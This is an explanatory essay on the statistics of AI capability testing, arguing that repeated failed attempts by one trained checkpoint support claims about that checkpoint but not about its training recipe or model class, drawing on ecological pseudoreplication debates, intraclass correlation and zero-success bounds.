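# One trained AI model as an experimental unit in tests for missing capabilities

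## What is an experimental unit, and why does it matter when a model fails every test?

An experimental unit is what a researcher counts when stating the size of an experiment. It is usually the patient in a drug trial, and it may be a plot of land in a farming trial or a whole classroom in a study of teaching methods. Statisticians developed the idea for agriculture in the 1920s, and biologists have since criticized their colleagues for counting the wrong thing. The same problem now arises in testing artificial intelligence. Suppose an evaluator gives one AI model a task 1,000 times, and it fails every time. The evaluator wants to conclude that the model cannot do the task. Whether the results support that conclusion depends on whether the 1,000 failures count as 1,000 pieces of evidence, twenty, or one.

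Such a sentence is an inability claim, meaning a claim that a model lacks a stated capability, supported by failed attempts. Inability claims matter most when the capability is dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks, because a developer can use fewer safeguards when releasing a model that lacks it. Testing can stop after one success, which shows that the model can do the task, but one failure shows only that the model did not do it that time. The evaluator therefore collects many failures, hoping that together they support the claim.

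### The parts of a test

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a program uses to continue a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A training run is one execution of the process that sets the weights, and it ends in a checkpoint, which is one fixed set of trained weights. A model's name normally refers to a checkpoint. The data, architecture and settings make up the training recipe, which a developer can use for several runs. Runs of the same recipe still differ if they start from different seeds, the numbers that fix random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. An outside evaluator usually gets one checkpoint from one run.

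An attempt is one run of the model on one task from a fresh start. Two attempts at the same task can go differently because the model chooses each next token partly by chance. The temperature setting controls how random that choice is, but setting it to zero does not remove all the variation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside testers, attributes the remaining variation to causes other than sampling, such as the way a provider batches requests.

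A bare model only produces text. To run code or search files, it needs a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and software around it. *SIA* (2026), a paper on AI agents that improve themselves, uses "scaffold" for every fixed part of an agent apart from the weights, including the standing prompt, the code that carries out the model's tool calls and the code that picks out its final answer. The tester also sets the budget, which is how many tokens or how much compute the model may use on a task.

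Choosing these things well is a large part of elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model can give. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses the term a little more broadly, to mean bringing performance to whatever level the evaluation is meant to measure, and warns that poor elicitation can make a model look much weaker than it is. A model's performance with a prompt that suits it badly gives little idea of what it could do with a better prompt.

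Suppose the evaluator's 1,000 failures came from 20 tasks of one kind, such as practice networks to break into. The model made 50 attempts at each task, with the same scaffold, budget and weights every time. The 1,000 attempts therefore cover 20 tasks and one training run. The Network recommends running several attempts per task to reduce uncertainty and to measure the variation that comes from sampling. Its guide does not cover how to interpret the results, which is where the evaluator's difficulty begins.

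### What a run of failures can rule out

A model that fails all *n* tries may still have a success rate above zero. For example, a model that succeeds on average once in 500 tries has about a four in five chance of failing 100 tries in a row. The evaluator can calculate how high the success rate could be before *n* straight failures would be surprising.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a small trial ends and no patient has had the side effect they feared. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set out the exact answer, which carries over to attempts without change. Let *p* be the chance of success on each attempt, and let the attempts be independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the success rate, the less likely a clean run of failures becomes. At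 95% confidence the evaluator looks for the value of *p* at which that run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The zero-success bound is the highest success rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with observing no successes. A model with a higher rate would produce at least one success in more than 95% of repeats of the full set of tests.

When *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients. Keyhole surgery was booming, and surgeons were announcing series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch and colleagues reminded them that such events could still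 happen even if nobody had seen one yet.

| Independent tries, all failures (*n*) | Zero-success bound at 95% confidence | Shortcut, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | meaningless |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Ten straight failures are consistent with a model that succeeds one time in four. An evaluator who wants to put the rate below 5% needs 59 straight failures. Researchers can also use the formula to choose a sample size when planning a study. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug whose early doses leave up to 31% of patients with permanent hearing loss. Because 31% is a high threshold, seven patients are enough to test a protective treatment taken with the drug. If none of them loses hearing, the researchers can put the rate below 31% with 90% confidence.

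The bound is an upper limit, but it is easy to mistake for an estimate. Drug-safety staff use the 3/*n* rule to assign a frequency to side effects that never appeared in the trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the result can be higher than the true frequency. Likewise, a bound of 13.9% is no reason to think that a model succeeds 13.9% of the time, or that it ever succeeds.

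In the table, the bound for the evaluator's log depends on what *n* counts. It is 0.3% if *n* is the number of attempts and 13.9% if *n* is the number of tasks. If *n* is the number of training runs, the bound is 95%, so the evaluator has learned almost nothing.

All three figures are correct, but they are upper bounds on different quantities. The 0.3% is for the average chance that another attempt at these same 20 tasks would succeed, with this checkpoint, scaffold and budget. The 13.9% is for the share of all tasks of this kind that the model would solve at least once in 50 attempts, assuming the 20 tasks were a random sample of that kind. The 95% is for the share of all possible training runs of the recipe that would produce a model able to solve at least one of the 20 tasks under the same test.

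The derivation multiplies (1 − *p*) by itself *n* times, which is valid only if every try is an independent draw from the population that the claim is about. Carter and Woolson assume *n* independent patients, an assumption that rarely needs defending because each patient is a different person. It is less obvious that fifty attempts at one task by one set of weights meet this condition.

### Leaves on a lake bottom

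Ecologists use the term "pseudoreplication" for getting the experimental unit wrong. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) introduced the term with a series of small imaginary studies of rotting leaves.

A researcher wants to know how fast maple leaves decompose on a lake bottom under one metre of water. She fills eight small net bags with leaves, places them together at one spot at that depth, collects them after a month and calculates the average loss. Hurlbert considers this procedure acceptable within its limits. But because all eight bags lay at one spot, they provide no information about how the rate varies along the one-metre depth line, and their average is a weak basis for a statement about the whole line.

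Next she wants to compare depths, so she puts eight bags at one metre and eight at ten metres, again using a single spot at each depth. A significance test on the sixteen bags is legitimate, but if it finds a difference, that difference is between two spots. Two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much, and she has no way of knowing. If she reports that depth affects decomposition, she has committed pseudoreplication. To support that conclusion, she would have had to scatter the bags over several spots at each depth. The spots are the experimental units in this study, and Hurlbert regards the bags as measuring instruments.

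He formally defines pseudoreplication as testing for an effect with "an error term inappropriate to the hypothesis being considered". The error term is the chance variation with which the researcher compares a difference. To test the hypothesis about depths, the researcher needs to know how much places vary, but eight bags at one spot only show how much bags vary.

Whether data are pseudoreplicated therefore depends on the claim they are used to support. The eight bags that fail to support a claim about the one-metre line are good evidence about the spot where they lay. Hurlbert insists that the fault lies in the combination of a design with an analysis that does not suit the hypothesis. In studies that only take measurements, he writes, it often arises because the researcher sampled a smaller space than the inference space, the full range of cases that the conclusion is meant to cover. For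 the evaluator, the inference space could be one checkpoint with one scaffold on 20 tasks, or everything that the recipe might ever produce. The same log is much better evidence for a conclusion about the first than about the second.

Hurlbert calls these studies mensurative, because the researcher measures something at one or more points and assigns nothing. In a manipulative experiment, the researcher gives different treatments to different units and can decide at random which unit gets which. His example compares oak leaves with maple leaves. If all the oak bags go into one small plot and all the maple bags into the plot next to it, any difference between the plots will look like a difference between the species. If the researcher mixes the bags at random within one plot, she can validly compare the species at that location. Broader claims require replicates of larger units. To make a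 claim about the one-metre line, she needs two or more randomly chosen points along it, and to make a claim about lakes of a certain class, she needs a sample of those lakes.

The evaluator's test is mensurative because the evaluator measured the model 1,000 times without assigning it to a treatment, much as the first researcher measured one spot with eight bags. The test would become manipulative if the evaluator randomly assigned attempts to two scaffolds and compared the results. The danger in a comparison is finding a spurious effect. A plain record of failures doesn't estimate an effect, so the danger there is drawing a conclusion broader than the measurements support.

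Not every researcher accepts that pseudoreplication is as serious as Hurlbert thought, but he found that it was common. He reviewed 156 papers on manipulative field experiments, most of them from the late 1970s, and found pseudoreplication in 48 of the 176 studies they reported, or 27%. But 75 of the studies used no inferential statistics, so they could not have contained the error. Among the 101 that used them, the share was 48%. Hurlbert considered the papers representative, though he had not drawn them at random.

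The rate also varied by subject. It was 10% in studies of freshwater plankton, where field experiments are comparatively easy to set up, and 50% in studies of small mammals, where they are very difficult. Researchers skimped on replication where it was hard. Anyone testing AI models has a stronger incentive to do the same, because another attempt is cheap but another training run of a large model is very expensive.

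### What the conclusion is about, what gets assigned, what gets measured

Hurlbert's example has two levels, bags and places, but most biology experiments have more, and so does the evaluator's log. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) describes a researcher who thinks that male mice have heavier brains than female mice. He could weigh one male brain and one female brain five times each, or weigh five male brains and five female brains once each. Both designs give him ten numbers, from which he can compute a p-value, the usual measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no real difference. In the first design the p-value is meaningless, because the hypothesis is about the sexes and he has only one member of each. Weighing the same two brains repeatedly only makes his measurements of those two brains more precise.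 Lazic and colleagues add that even a clever statistical model cannot repair the design afterwards.

They distinguish three units to avoid confusion in such cases. The biological unit is the entity the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about; since a checkpoint is not biological, "unit of interest" is a better name here. The experimental unit is the entity the researcher randomly and independently assigns to a condition, and the number of experimental units is the sample size. The observational unit is the entity on which the researcher takes a single measurement, and adding more observational units does not increase the sample size.

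Often all three units are the same animal, and there is no need to distinguish them. They differ in an example from Reynolds (2026), in *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments*. Eight mice live in two cages of four. All the mice in one cage get drug A, and all the mice in the other get drug B. The researcher wants to learn about mice and measures individual mice, but assigned the drugs by cage, so the sample size is two. Lazic and colleagues explain that the shared cage matters because if somebody accidentally puts a double dose in the water bottle, every mouse that drinks from it gets the same error, and measuring more of those mice will not average it out. They count a unit as a genuine replicate only if the researcher assigns and treats it independently and it does not influence the other units.

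Two other cases from Lazic and colleagues are closer to that of a trained model. One is the hypothesis that outbred mice are cleverer than inbred mice. A laboratory with a single strain of each cannot test it, however many mice of each strain it owns, because the unit of interest is the strain, and any two strains may differ for reasons unrelated to inbreeding. The other is an experiment on one line of cultured cells, which a laboratory repeats on three days, with several wells per day and several cells per well. Lazic and colleagues ask whether the sample size is the number of days, wells or cells, or whether it might be one, since there was only one cell line. The answer depends on whether the conclusion is about that cell line or about the tissue it came from.

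The observational unit in the evaluator's log is the attempt. The unit of interest depends on the claim. If the claim is "This checkpoint cannot do these tasks," the unit is the checkpoint, which the evaluator has tested. If it is "Models trained this way cannot do these tasks," the unit is the training run, and the evaluator has seen only one. Strictly speaking, there is no experimental unit, because the evaluator assigned no treatments. Hurlbert still uses the term for the places in his comparison of depths, and the useful question in such cases is the one he asks about the bags: which entity would have to vary for the measurements to cover the claim?

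Lazic and colleagues also checked how often published work gets this right. They chose studies in which researchers treat animal parents and then measure the offspring, because regulators give clear guidance on these. The treated parent is the experimental unit, so one treated mother counts as one unit even if she has ten pups. They drew 200 papers at random from those published between 2011 and 2016, roughly thirty years after Hurlbert's paper. In 46%, the researchers had treated pseudoreplicates as genuine replicates, and only 22% used the correct sample size. The remaining 32% gave too little information to decide. Lazic and colleagues reasonably suspected that most of those were wrong too, because researchers who had avoided the error would have said so.

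### When measurements are partly alike

So far the choice has looked stark: 1,000 or 20 or 1. In practice measurements within a group are usually somewhat alike without being copies of each other, and statisticians have a way to price the resemblance. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of total variation that lies between groups:

ρ = between-group variance / (between-group variance + within-group variance).

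ρ is 0 when the members of each group vary but every group has the same average, and 1 when the groups differ but the members of each group are identical.

*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) works through an example with two rats and ten measurements on each. The rats come from a population whose true average is 50. The variance between the rats is 83.3 and the variance within them is 16.6, so ρ is 0.83. A researcher who treats the 20 measurements as independent gets a 95% confidence interval from 32.9 to 40.2, which looks precise but misses the true value. A researcher who averages each rat's measurements first and analyzes the two averages gets an interval from −46.3 to 119.4. This interval is too wide to be useful, but it reflects the uncertainty in a sample of two rats. Taking more measurements on the same two rats would narrow the first interval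 further and leave the second unchanged.

Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, explain how to turn ρ into a sample size. For groups of *k* members each, the design effect is

1 + (*k* − 1)ρ,

and dividing the total number of measurements by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information. With ρ at 0 the design effect is 1 and every measurement counts in full. With ρ at 1 it equals *k*, and each group, as the online textbook Rethinking Clinical Trials has it, contributes a single data point. Lazic's 20 measurements come out at 20 / (1 + 9 × 0.83), or about 2.4.

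In medicine, ρ is usually far smaller than it was for those rats. *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation from primary care research* (2004) reports a median of 0.010 over 1,039 variables, although the highest value was 0.840. The correlation tends to be larger when the outcome depends on something the whole cluster shares. In *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation* (1998), ρ was 0.0036 for patients' cholesterol, which varies mostly from person to person, and 0.019 in a trial of guidelines for x-ray referrals, where the doctor's habits affect every patient in the practice. Failures caused by something all the attempts share, such as a tool missing from the scaffold, should therefore be strongly correlated.

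Even a small ρ can greatly reduce the effective sample size when groups are large. Between November 2020 and April 2021, researchers in rural Bangladesh tested whether handing out and promoting face masks would reduce Covid-19. They assigned 300 whole villages to receive masks and 300 to a control group, with 342,183 adults in all. Recht (2021), in *The cult of statistical significance and the Bangladesh Mask RCT*, used the published totals of 1,086 confirmed symptomatic cases in the mask villages and 1,106 in the somewhat smaller control group. Treating every villager as independent, he got a p-value of 0.009, well under the usual threshold of 0.05. But neighbours infect one another and share habits. Recht estimated ρ at 0.007 from the control villages. With about 570 people to a village, the design effect is about 5, the effective sample size falls to just under 70,000, and the p-value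 rises to 0.14.

Recht, a critic of the trial, used raw totals without the adjustments for other variables in the trial's own analysis, so the calculation does not settle what masks did. It does show how much a correlation of less than one per cent can matter. The formula also limits how much enrolling more people in each village can help. As *k* grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of groups divided by ρ, here 600 / 0.007, or roughly 86,000. This is why Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce advise adding groups rather than adding members to existing groups.

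The evaluator can group the 1,000 attempts by task, as 20 groups of 50, and estimate how many independent attempts they equal as evidence about tasks of that kind in general. At ρ = 0 they count as 1,000, and the zero-success bound is 0.3%. At ρ = 0.1 they count as about 169, with a bound of 1.8%. At ρ = 0.5 they count as 39, with a bound of 7.4%, and at ρ = 1 they count as 20, with the 13.9% bound shown in the table. The figures for ρ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5 are approximate because they use the design effect, which describes the precision of an average, in the zero-success formula.

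A worse problem arises only when the record contains no successes. Every score is zero, so the variance is zero both between and within tasks, and the evaluator can't estimate ρ from the log. Recht's data, by contrast, included some infections. The evaluator has to use a value from tests on which the model sometimes succeeded, or assume one and state the assumption.

Grouping by training run is even harder, because all 1,000 then fall into a single group, whose effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ. Estimating ρ requires measuring the variance between runs, which is impossible with only one run, even if the model succeeds half the time.

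## When is testing one model many times pseudoreplication, and when is it not?

If all 1,000 of an evaluator's failed attempts come from one checkpoint, whether this is pseudoreplication depends on what the evaluator concludes from them, as with the leaf bags at one spot. In studies that only take measurements, Hurlbert considers spreading the measurements in a way that suits the hypothesis to be the most critical part of the design. He refers readers to textbooks on sampling, rather than on experiments, for how to do this. An evaluator can likewise ask what population the attempts were drawn from.

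If the evaluator writes that other models trained in the same way would probably fail too, readers can see that this is a guess from one case. It becomes pseudoreplication only when the evaluator attaches the 0.3% bound to it, because that bound reflects how much one model's attempts vary, not how much training runs vary.

### Four claims from one log

An evaluator could use the same log to support at least four inability claims, each broader than the one above it in the table.

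| Claim | Unit of interest | What the evaluator would have to replicate |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol claim: this checkpoint cannot do the task under this test protocol | The checkpoint, with its scaffold, prompt and budget fixed | Attempts, and also tasks if the claim covers untested ones |
| Elicitation claim: this checkpoint cannot do the task under any elicitation | The checkpoint combined with a way of eliciting its performance | Elicitation methods |
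| Recipe claim: no checkpoint from this training recipe can do the task under this protocol | The training run | Training runs with different seeds |
| Class claim: no model of this size or class can do the task under this protocol | The model, including the recipe behind it | Recipes, preferably from several developers |

The log is good evidence for the protocol claim, which doesn't require training a second model. The bound is 0.3% for these 20 tasks, or 13.9% for tasks of the same kind.

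The elicitation claim is harder to support, and more attempts with the same prompt do not help. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, explains the difficulty from the standpoint of linguistics. He distinguishes a language model from the characters, or "entities", it simulates when prompted. Nobody can test the model without simulating an entity, so Milička takes the statement that language models cannot do something to mean only that "we failed to find an entity based on this model that can".

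Sampling many elicitation methods would help, but less than it seems. Suppose the evaluator draws 59 methods at random from a long list, and all of them fail. The zero-success bound then puts the share of working methods on the list below 5%. But the claim is that no method works, on the list or off it, and a determined user needs only one. The claim therefore depends on the best method, which random sampling is a poor way to find.

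For the recipe claim, the 1,000 attempts count as a single observation, so the 95% bound for a single observation applies. The class claim is broader, and ten more runs of the same recipe would not support it, just as ten more mice of one inbred strain would not help Lazic and colleagues' laboratory learn about inbreeding. The evaluator would need models that differ in data and architecture, and would also have to define which models belong to the class, which is difficult when developers keep adding new ones.

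A single success by the tested checkpoint refutes all four claims at once. Only the failures lose force as the claim widens.

### Lin's rule for choosing the unit

Psychologists who give language models personality tests and reasoning puzzles can easily collect thousands of answers from a handful of models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes the unit of observation, which is one response to one item in one session, from the experimental unit, which depends on the design. In Lin's account, the researcher may sample experimental units instead of assigning them to conditions. The experimental unit is the model if the study compares several models, the prompt condition if it varies the prompt given to one model, and the session if it repeats the same test to see how stable the scores are, because answers within a session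 share a conversation history.

According to Lin, the usual methods for clustered data need about 20 models to give stable estimates, and all of them become highly unreliable with fewer than five. In that case, Lin says, researchers should treat their results as essentially descriptive and not generalize beyond the models they tested. Lin thinks researchers who want to generalize do better to sample many independent questions from a defined population.

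This advice suits the protocol claim, because the evaluator's attempts are sessions in Lin's sense and the claim only requires a description of the tested model. A descriptive analysis still lets the evaluator draw conclusions about further attempts and, with a good sample of tasks, about further tasks. But the evaluator must be sure that every attempt used the same checkpoint. A log that spans a model update mixes two experimental units under one name. Lin warns that providers update models without notice, and cites substantial differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on several tests.

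For the elicitation claim, Lin's rule correctly picks out the prompt condition, but Lin has a different purpose. A psychologist hopes that a finding will hold when the wording changes and suspects an artifact if it does not. In Lin's example, GPT-4's accuracy on a puzzle about false beliefs fell from 97.5% to 0% when the experimenters placed an object on a box instead of in it. The psychologist concludes that the high score was misleading. An evaluator looking for a dangerous capability cannot discount a success in this way, because breaking into a network with even one prompt out of fifty shows that the model can do it.

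Lin also reports that GPT-4 failed a test on social blunders when asked directly whether a speaker had known something, but passed when asked whether it was more likely that the speaker had known or had not. GPT-4 could do the reasoning but tended to avoid definite answers. Repeating the direct question a thousand times would have given a very precise estimate of the failure rate without revealing the ability.

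The rule has a gap when the claim is about a training recipe. Lin gives the model, the prompt condition and the session as examples of experimental units, but not the training run. This omission is understandable because a psychologist who studies a commercial model has no access to other runs of its recipe. But a study whose highest-level unit is the model cannot separate the effects of the recipe from those of the random seed.

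When a claim is about a class of models, the unit is the model, so an evaluator who tests one model has described only one member of the class. Even a fairly large number of models may be too few. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) measured the cultural values expressed in the answers of 20 models. It notes that ranking models requires treating each model as a cluster, and that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time. The study used the test scenario, rather than the model, as its unit of analysis.

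### Where the charge is sound

The clearest published case of pseudoreplication in work on language models comes from medicine. In 2024 von Wedel and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that GPT-3.5 was biased towards prestigious universities. They had asked it to accept or reject 30 medical abstracts. Each abstract had 30 versions, each version naming one of 30 universities, ten from each of three tiers of prestige. They submitted each of the 900 resulting texts 250 times, which produced 225,000 decisions. The model accepted 38.4% of the submissions with a top-tier name, 37.5% with a middle-tier name and 36.7% with a low-tier name. With so many decisions, even these small differences were highly statistically significant.

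In *Establishing best practices in large language model research*, Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the data and compared the procedure to asking one forgetful person the same survey question 250 times and treating the answers as if they came from 250 people. The intraclass correlation was 0.69, so by the design-effect formula the 250 repeats of each text carried as much information as 1.45 independent ones. Accounting for this raised the p-value for the difference between the top and middle tiers from less than 0.001 to 0.27. It also lowered the study's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of five percentage points, from 100% to 33%. With so little power, the data do not show that the model was unbiased either.

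The disputed claim was about a single model, so testing more models would not have repaired the study. The conditions differed in the name of the university, and each tier had only ten names. The 250 repeats measured very precisely how GPT-3.5 handled those 900 texts, but the conclusion was about prestige, and ten other famous universities might have fared differently. Gallo and colleagues recommend planning for the correlation, which in this case would have meant using more abstracts.

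They also checked whether varying the prompt makes answers less alike. In data from an earlier study that used five prompting strategies for medical diagnosis, the intraclass correlation was 0.73. At that value, the design-effect formula implies that five answers provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. An evaluator who sees a model fail a task with five prompts may therefore have learned little more than from one prompt, at least if the prompts are as similar in their effects as these were.

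A related mistake can occur in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, warns against counting several model runs over the same few tasks as independent evidence. Suppose four models each attempt the same three tasks and all twelve attempts fail. These attempts are not twelve independent draws from any population, so the zero-success bound of 22% for twelve independent tries does not apply. With three tasks, the bound on the share of such tasks that at least one of these models would solve is 63%. With four models, the bound on the share of such models that would solve at least one of these tasks is 53%.

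An inability claim can also turn into a comparison when someone gives a reason for the failures. For example, a developer might remove virology texts from the training data to keep a model from giving dangerous advice. If the developer trains one model on the filtered data and one on the full data, gives each 1,000 attempts, and finds that the filtered model succeeds less often, that is good evidence that the two checkpoints differ. It is weak evidence that the filtering caused the difference, because the developer trained only one model on each dataset, and two runs on the same data might have differed as much.

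### Is pseudoreplication a "pseudoissue"?

Oksanen (2001), in *Logic of experiments in ecology*, objected to Hurlbert's standard, arguing that pseudoreplication is a "pseudoissue" and that the word is an unfair stigma. Oksanen studies large ecosystems, where researchers often cannot find or afford a second area to treat. He complained that his colleagues had responded to Hurlbert by shrinking their experiments until they could replicate them, even when they were testing theories about processes that occur only on a large scale.

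His main argument is about logic. A scientific prediction refers to every system of a certain kind, and "What applies to all must apply to any." A researcher can therefore test it on any one system. Replication becomes necessary only if ordinary variation between systems is large enough to produce or hide the predicted result. Oksanen expresses the risk of being misled by a difference between a treated and an untreated area as

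*p*₀ = *p*ₛ + *p*ₗ − *p*ₛ*p*ₗ.

Here *p*ₛ is the probability that sampling and measurement error produced the difference, and *p*ₗ is the probability that some local factor other than the treatment produced it. Statistical tests give *p*ₛ, but estimating *p*ₗ requires knowledge of the system. If experienced ecologists agree that *p*ₗ is close to zero, the statistical result can be accepted without replication. Oksanen's examples are classic experiments on rocky shores, in which ecologists removed an important species and the whole community changed far more than it normally would.

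Three years later, in *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters*, Hurlbert replied that Oksanen had attacked a claim Hurlbert never made. A study is not pseudoreplicated merely because it lacks replicates, and Hurlbert had accepted from the start that experiments on single lakes could advance science. He did admit that the abstract of his 1984 paper wrongly implied that no valid test is possible without replicated treatments. For example, if a farmer applies a different amount of fertilizer to each of several plots, no amount is repeated, but a researcher can still fit a line through the yields and use the scatter around it to judge whether fertilizer matters.

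Hurlbert's strongest point concerns experiments that compare two units by measuring each many times. No two plots of land are identical, so even if the treatment does nothing, a test with enough measurements will detect the existing difference between them. The rate of false positives therefore approaches 100% as the number of measurements grows. Half of those differences will lie in the direction that the theory predicts. Hurlbert concludes that such an experiment provides the weakest kind of confirmation imaginable.

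In *The devil lies in details*, Oksanen conceded that the label is fair when researchers present such a contrast as a statistically demonstrated effect of the treatment. But he rejected the figure of one half for his own kind of work, in which the theory predicts a change much larger than normal variation could cause. He gave the example of Galileo, who is said to have dropped a heavy ball and a light one from the tower of Pisa and seen them land almost together. With a hundred balls of each kind, Galileo would have found that the heavy ones landed significantly earlier, because of air resistance, and a mechanical reading of the statistics would have supported Aristotle's claim that heavier objects fall faster.

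Hurlbert's argument about two units applies especially strongly to AI because attempts are so easy to repeat. The developer with the filtered and unfiltered models can run 100,000 attempts on each and, unless both always fail, will almost certainly find a significant difference whether or not the filtering had any effect. The argument does not apply to a protocol claim, which involves no comparison. For that kind of claim, more attempts tighten the bound.

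As in the fertilizer example, a developer who trains one model at each of several sizes can fit a line through the scores and compare the trend with the scatter around it, even without replicates at any size. This gives some support to claims about how a capability depends on size within one family of models, if some of the models succeed some of the time.

By Oksanen's logic, testing one checkpoint is a fair attempt to refute an inability claim such as "No checkpoint from this recipe can do the task", because the claim covers every such checkpoint. But if the tested checkpoint fails, the claim gains little support. Oksanen's own standard is that a result supports a theory only if it was very unlikely to occur for unrelated reasons, and models often fail for unrelated reasons, such as a missing tool or a badly chosen prompt.

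His formula shows how much this matters. For an inability claim, let *p*ₛ be the chance that a model able to succeed once in 200 attempts fails 1,000 in a row, which is about 0.7%. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that something particular to this test, such as the scaffold or the seed, would make even a capable recipe look incapable. Then *p*₀ is 20.5%, and a million more attempts would lower it only to 20%. The 20% is invented, but any value well above zero would also limit how far more attempts could lower *p*₀.

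Oksanen would answer that a large enough effect makes local explanations implausible. But pass/fail scoring doesn't measure how large a failure is. A model that came within one command of breaking into the network scores zero, as does one that never found the login page. Evaluators can make use of Oksanen's argument by recording how far each attempt got. If a model never completed the second of thirty steps, it is much harder to believe that another seed would have carried it through all thirty. Recording progress helps less against the possibility that a better scaffold would have made every step easier.

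The ecologists Cottenie and De Meester held in 2003 that one sample is enough to confirm something about an individual system, but that researchers need replication to infer anything about a population. Oksanen quotes this distinction as an example of the outlook he criticizes. The distinction is accurate for trained models, because the protocol claim is about an individual and the recipe and class claims are about populations.

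### Testing the next model

Oksanen also believed that researchers can add replication later by repeating an experiment on other systems and pooling the results. Hurlbert doubted that pooling many weak studies would achieve much. A new language model usually comes out within weeks, and Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) base a procedure on this in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*.

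This procedure is meant to prevent p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until a result looks significant. Language models make p-hacking easy because a small change to the prompt or the temperature can shift the answers. The researcher first settles the method on existing models, then publishes a binding plan, known as a preregistration, which also states which future models would qualify. Because the researcher runs the decisive test on the first qualifying model to come out afterwards, they cannot tune the prompt to that model in advance.

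To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues used 20 models from four companies and two tasks with known answers. In one, the models judged whether people or AI had written 100 peer reviews from 2020, before AI tools were widely available. In the other, they judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, when the second day was no more likely than the first to be the lower. The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on each model. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, the effect disappeared on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 cases for the diaries. The team then followed its own procedure, preregistering the study in March 2026, and Grok 4.20 became the test model six days later. Of the seven combinations that had produced false effects on the previous model, six did not produce them on Grok 4.20.

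Part of the success with the diaries may be luck. The team counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs would reach that level about 30% of the time, so the next model would fall short about 70% of the time even if the procedure offered no protection. It actually fell short 73% of the time. The procedure did not seem to suppress real effects, though. When the team built true differences into the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a second test of the same model did.

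The study is about false discoveries, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities may instead be tempted to report false absences. A developer who wants a model to look harmless can try several prompts and report the one with which it fails. A protocol fixed before the model existed would prevent this. It would add no evidence about the previous checkpoint, however, because the next model is a new unit and may well succeed where its predecessor could not. Repeated over many releases, such tests would gradually build up evidence for or against a class claim. But they would weaken the elicitation claim, because an evaluator who has committed to a prompt in advance cannot adapt it to the new model, and a failure may mean only that the prompt suited the old one.

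## What changes when the subject can be copied and reset?

The warnings about pseudoreplication come from researchers who study living things. A patient remembers the last test, ages during the trial and differs from the patient in the next bed. A pond warms up in summer, no second pond quite matches it, and a researcher who adds insecticide can never get the untreated pond back. A checkpoint is a computer file, so after it fails to break into a practice network, an evaluator can erase every trace of the attempt and load the same file again. The evaluator can also run fifty copies at once, all starting from the same state.

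The purpose of the test differs too. Patients in a drug trial stand in for future patients. An evaluator who tests a checkpoint before its release may be testing the same model that the public will use. The evaluator does not need a sample of other models to decide whether to release that checkpoint.

### Which sources of error disappear

Ecologists keep some ponds untreated as controls mainly because ponds change by themselves. Hurlbert remarks that if researchers could be certain a system would stay constant without treatment, they would not need a separate control, because they could compare measurements from before and after the treatment. Frozen weights come closer to this ideal than any pond. An evaluator who tried one scaffold in March and another in May can compare the results without worrying that the weights changed in between.

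Change over time is one of seven "sources of confusion" that Hurlbert lists. Copying and resetting address only some of them.

| Source of confusion | Example from biology | Attempts by one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Change over time | A pond warms up | Gone from the weights, but websites, tools and serving software still change |
| Effects of the procedure | An injection disturbs a mouse whatever the syringe holds | A reset removes after-effects, but the prompt and scaffold still shape each attempt |
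| Experimenter bias | A researcher puts the healthier animals in the treated group | Remains, because the evaluator chooses prompts and judges borderline results |
| Random error by the experimenter | Doses vary slightly | Nearly gone, because a script can send exactly the same prompt every time |
| Variation between units | No two ponds are alike | Gone between copies, but not between training runs |
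| Chance events during the experiment | A heater breaks down | Remains, because servers time out and practice networks crash |
| Hidden interference with one treatment | Hawks hunt from the posts of a fence meant to keep foxes out | Remains, for example when a tool is broken in only one scaffold |

Some experiments are much easier because the copies don't vary. Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns attempts to two scaffolds and runs each attempt in its own sealed environment. The attempts then meet Lazic and colleagues' conditions for genuine replicates, and the experiment can show which scaffold works better for this checkpoint.

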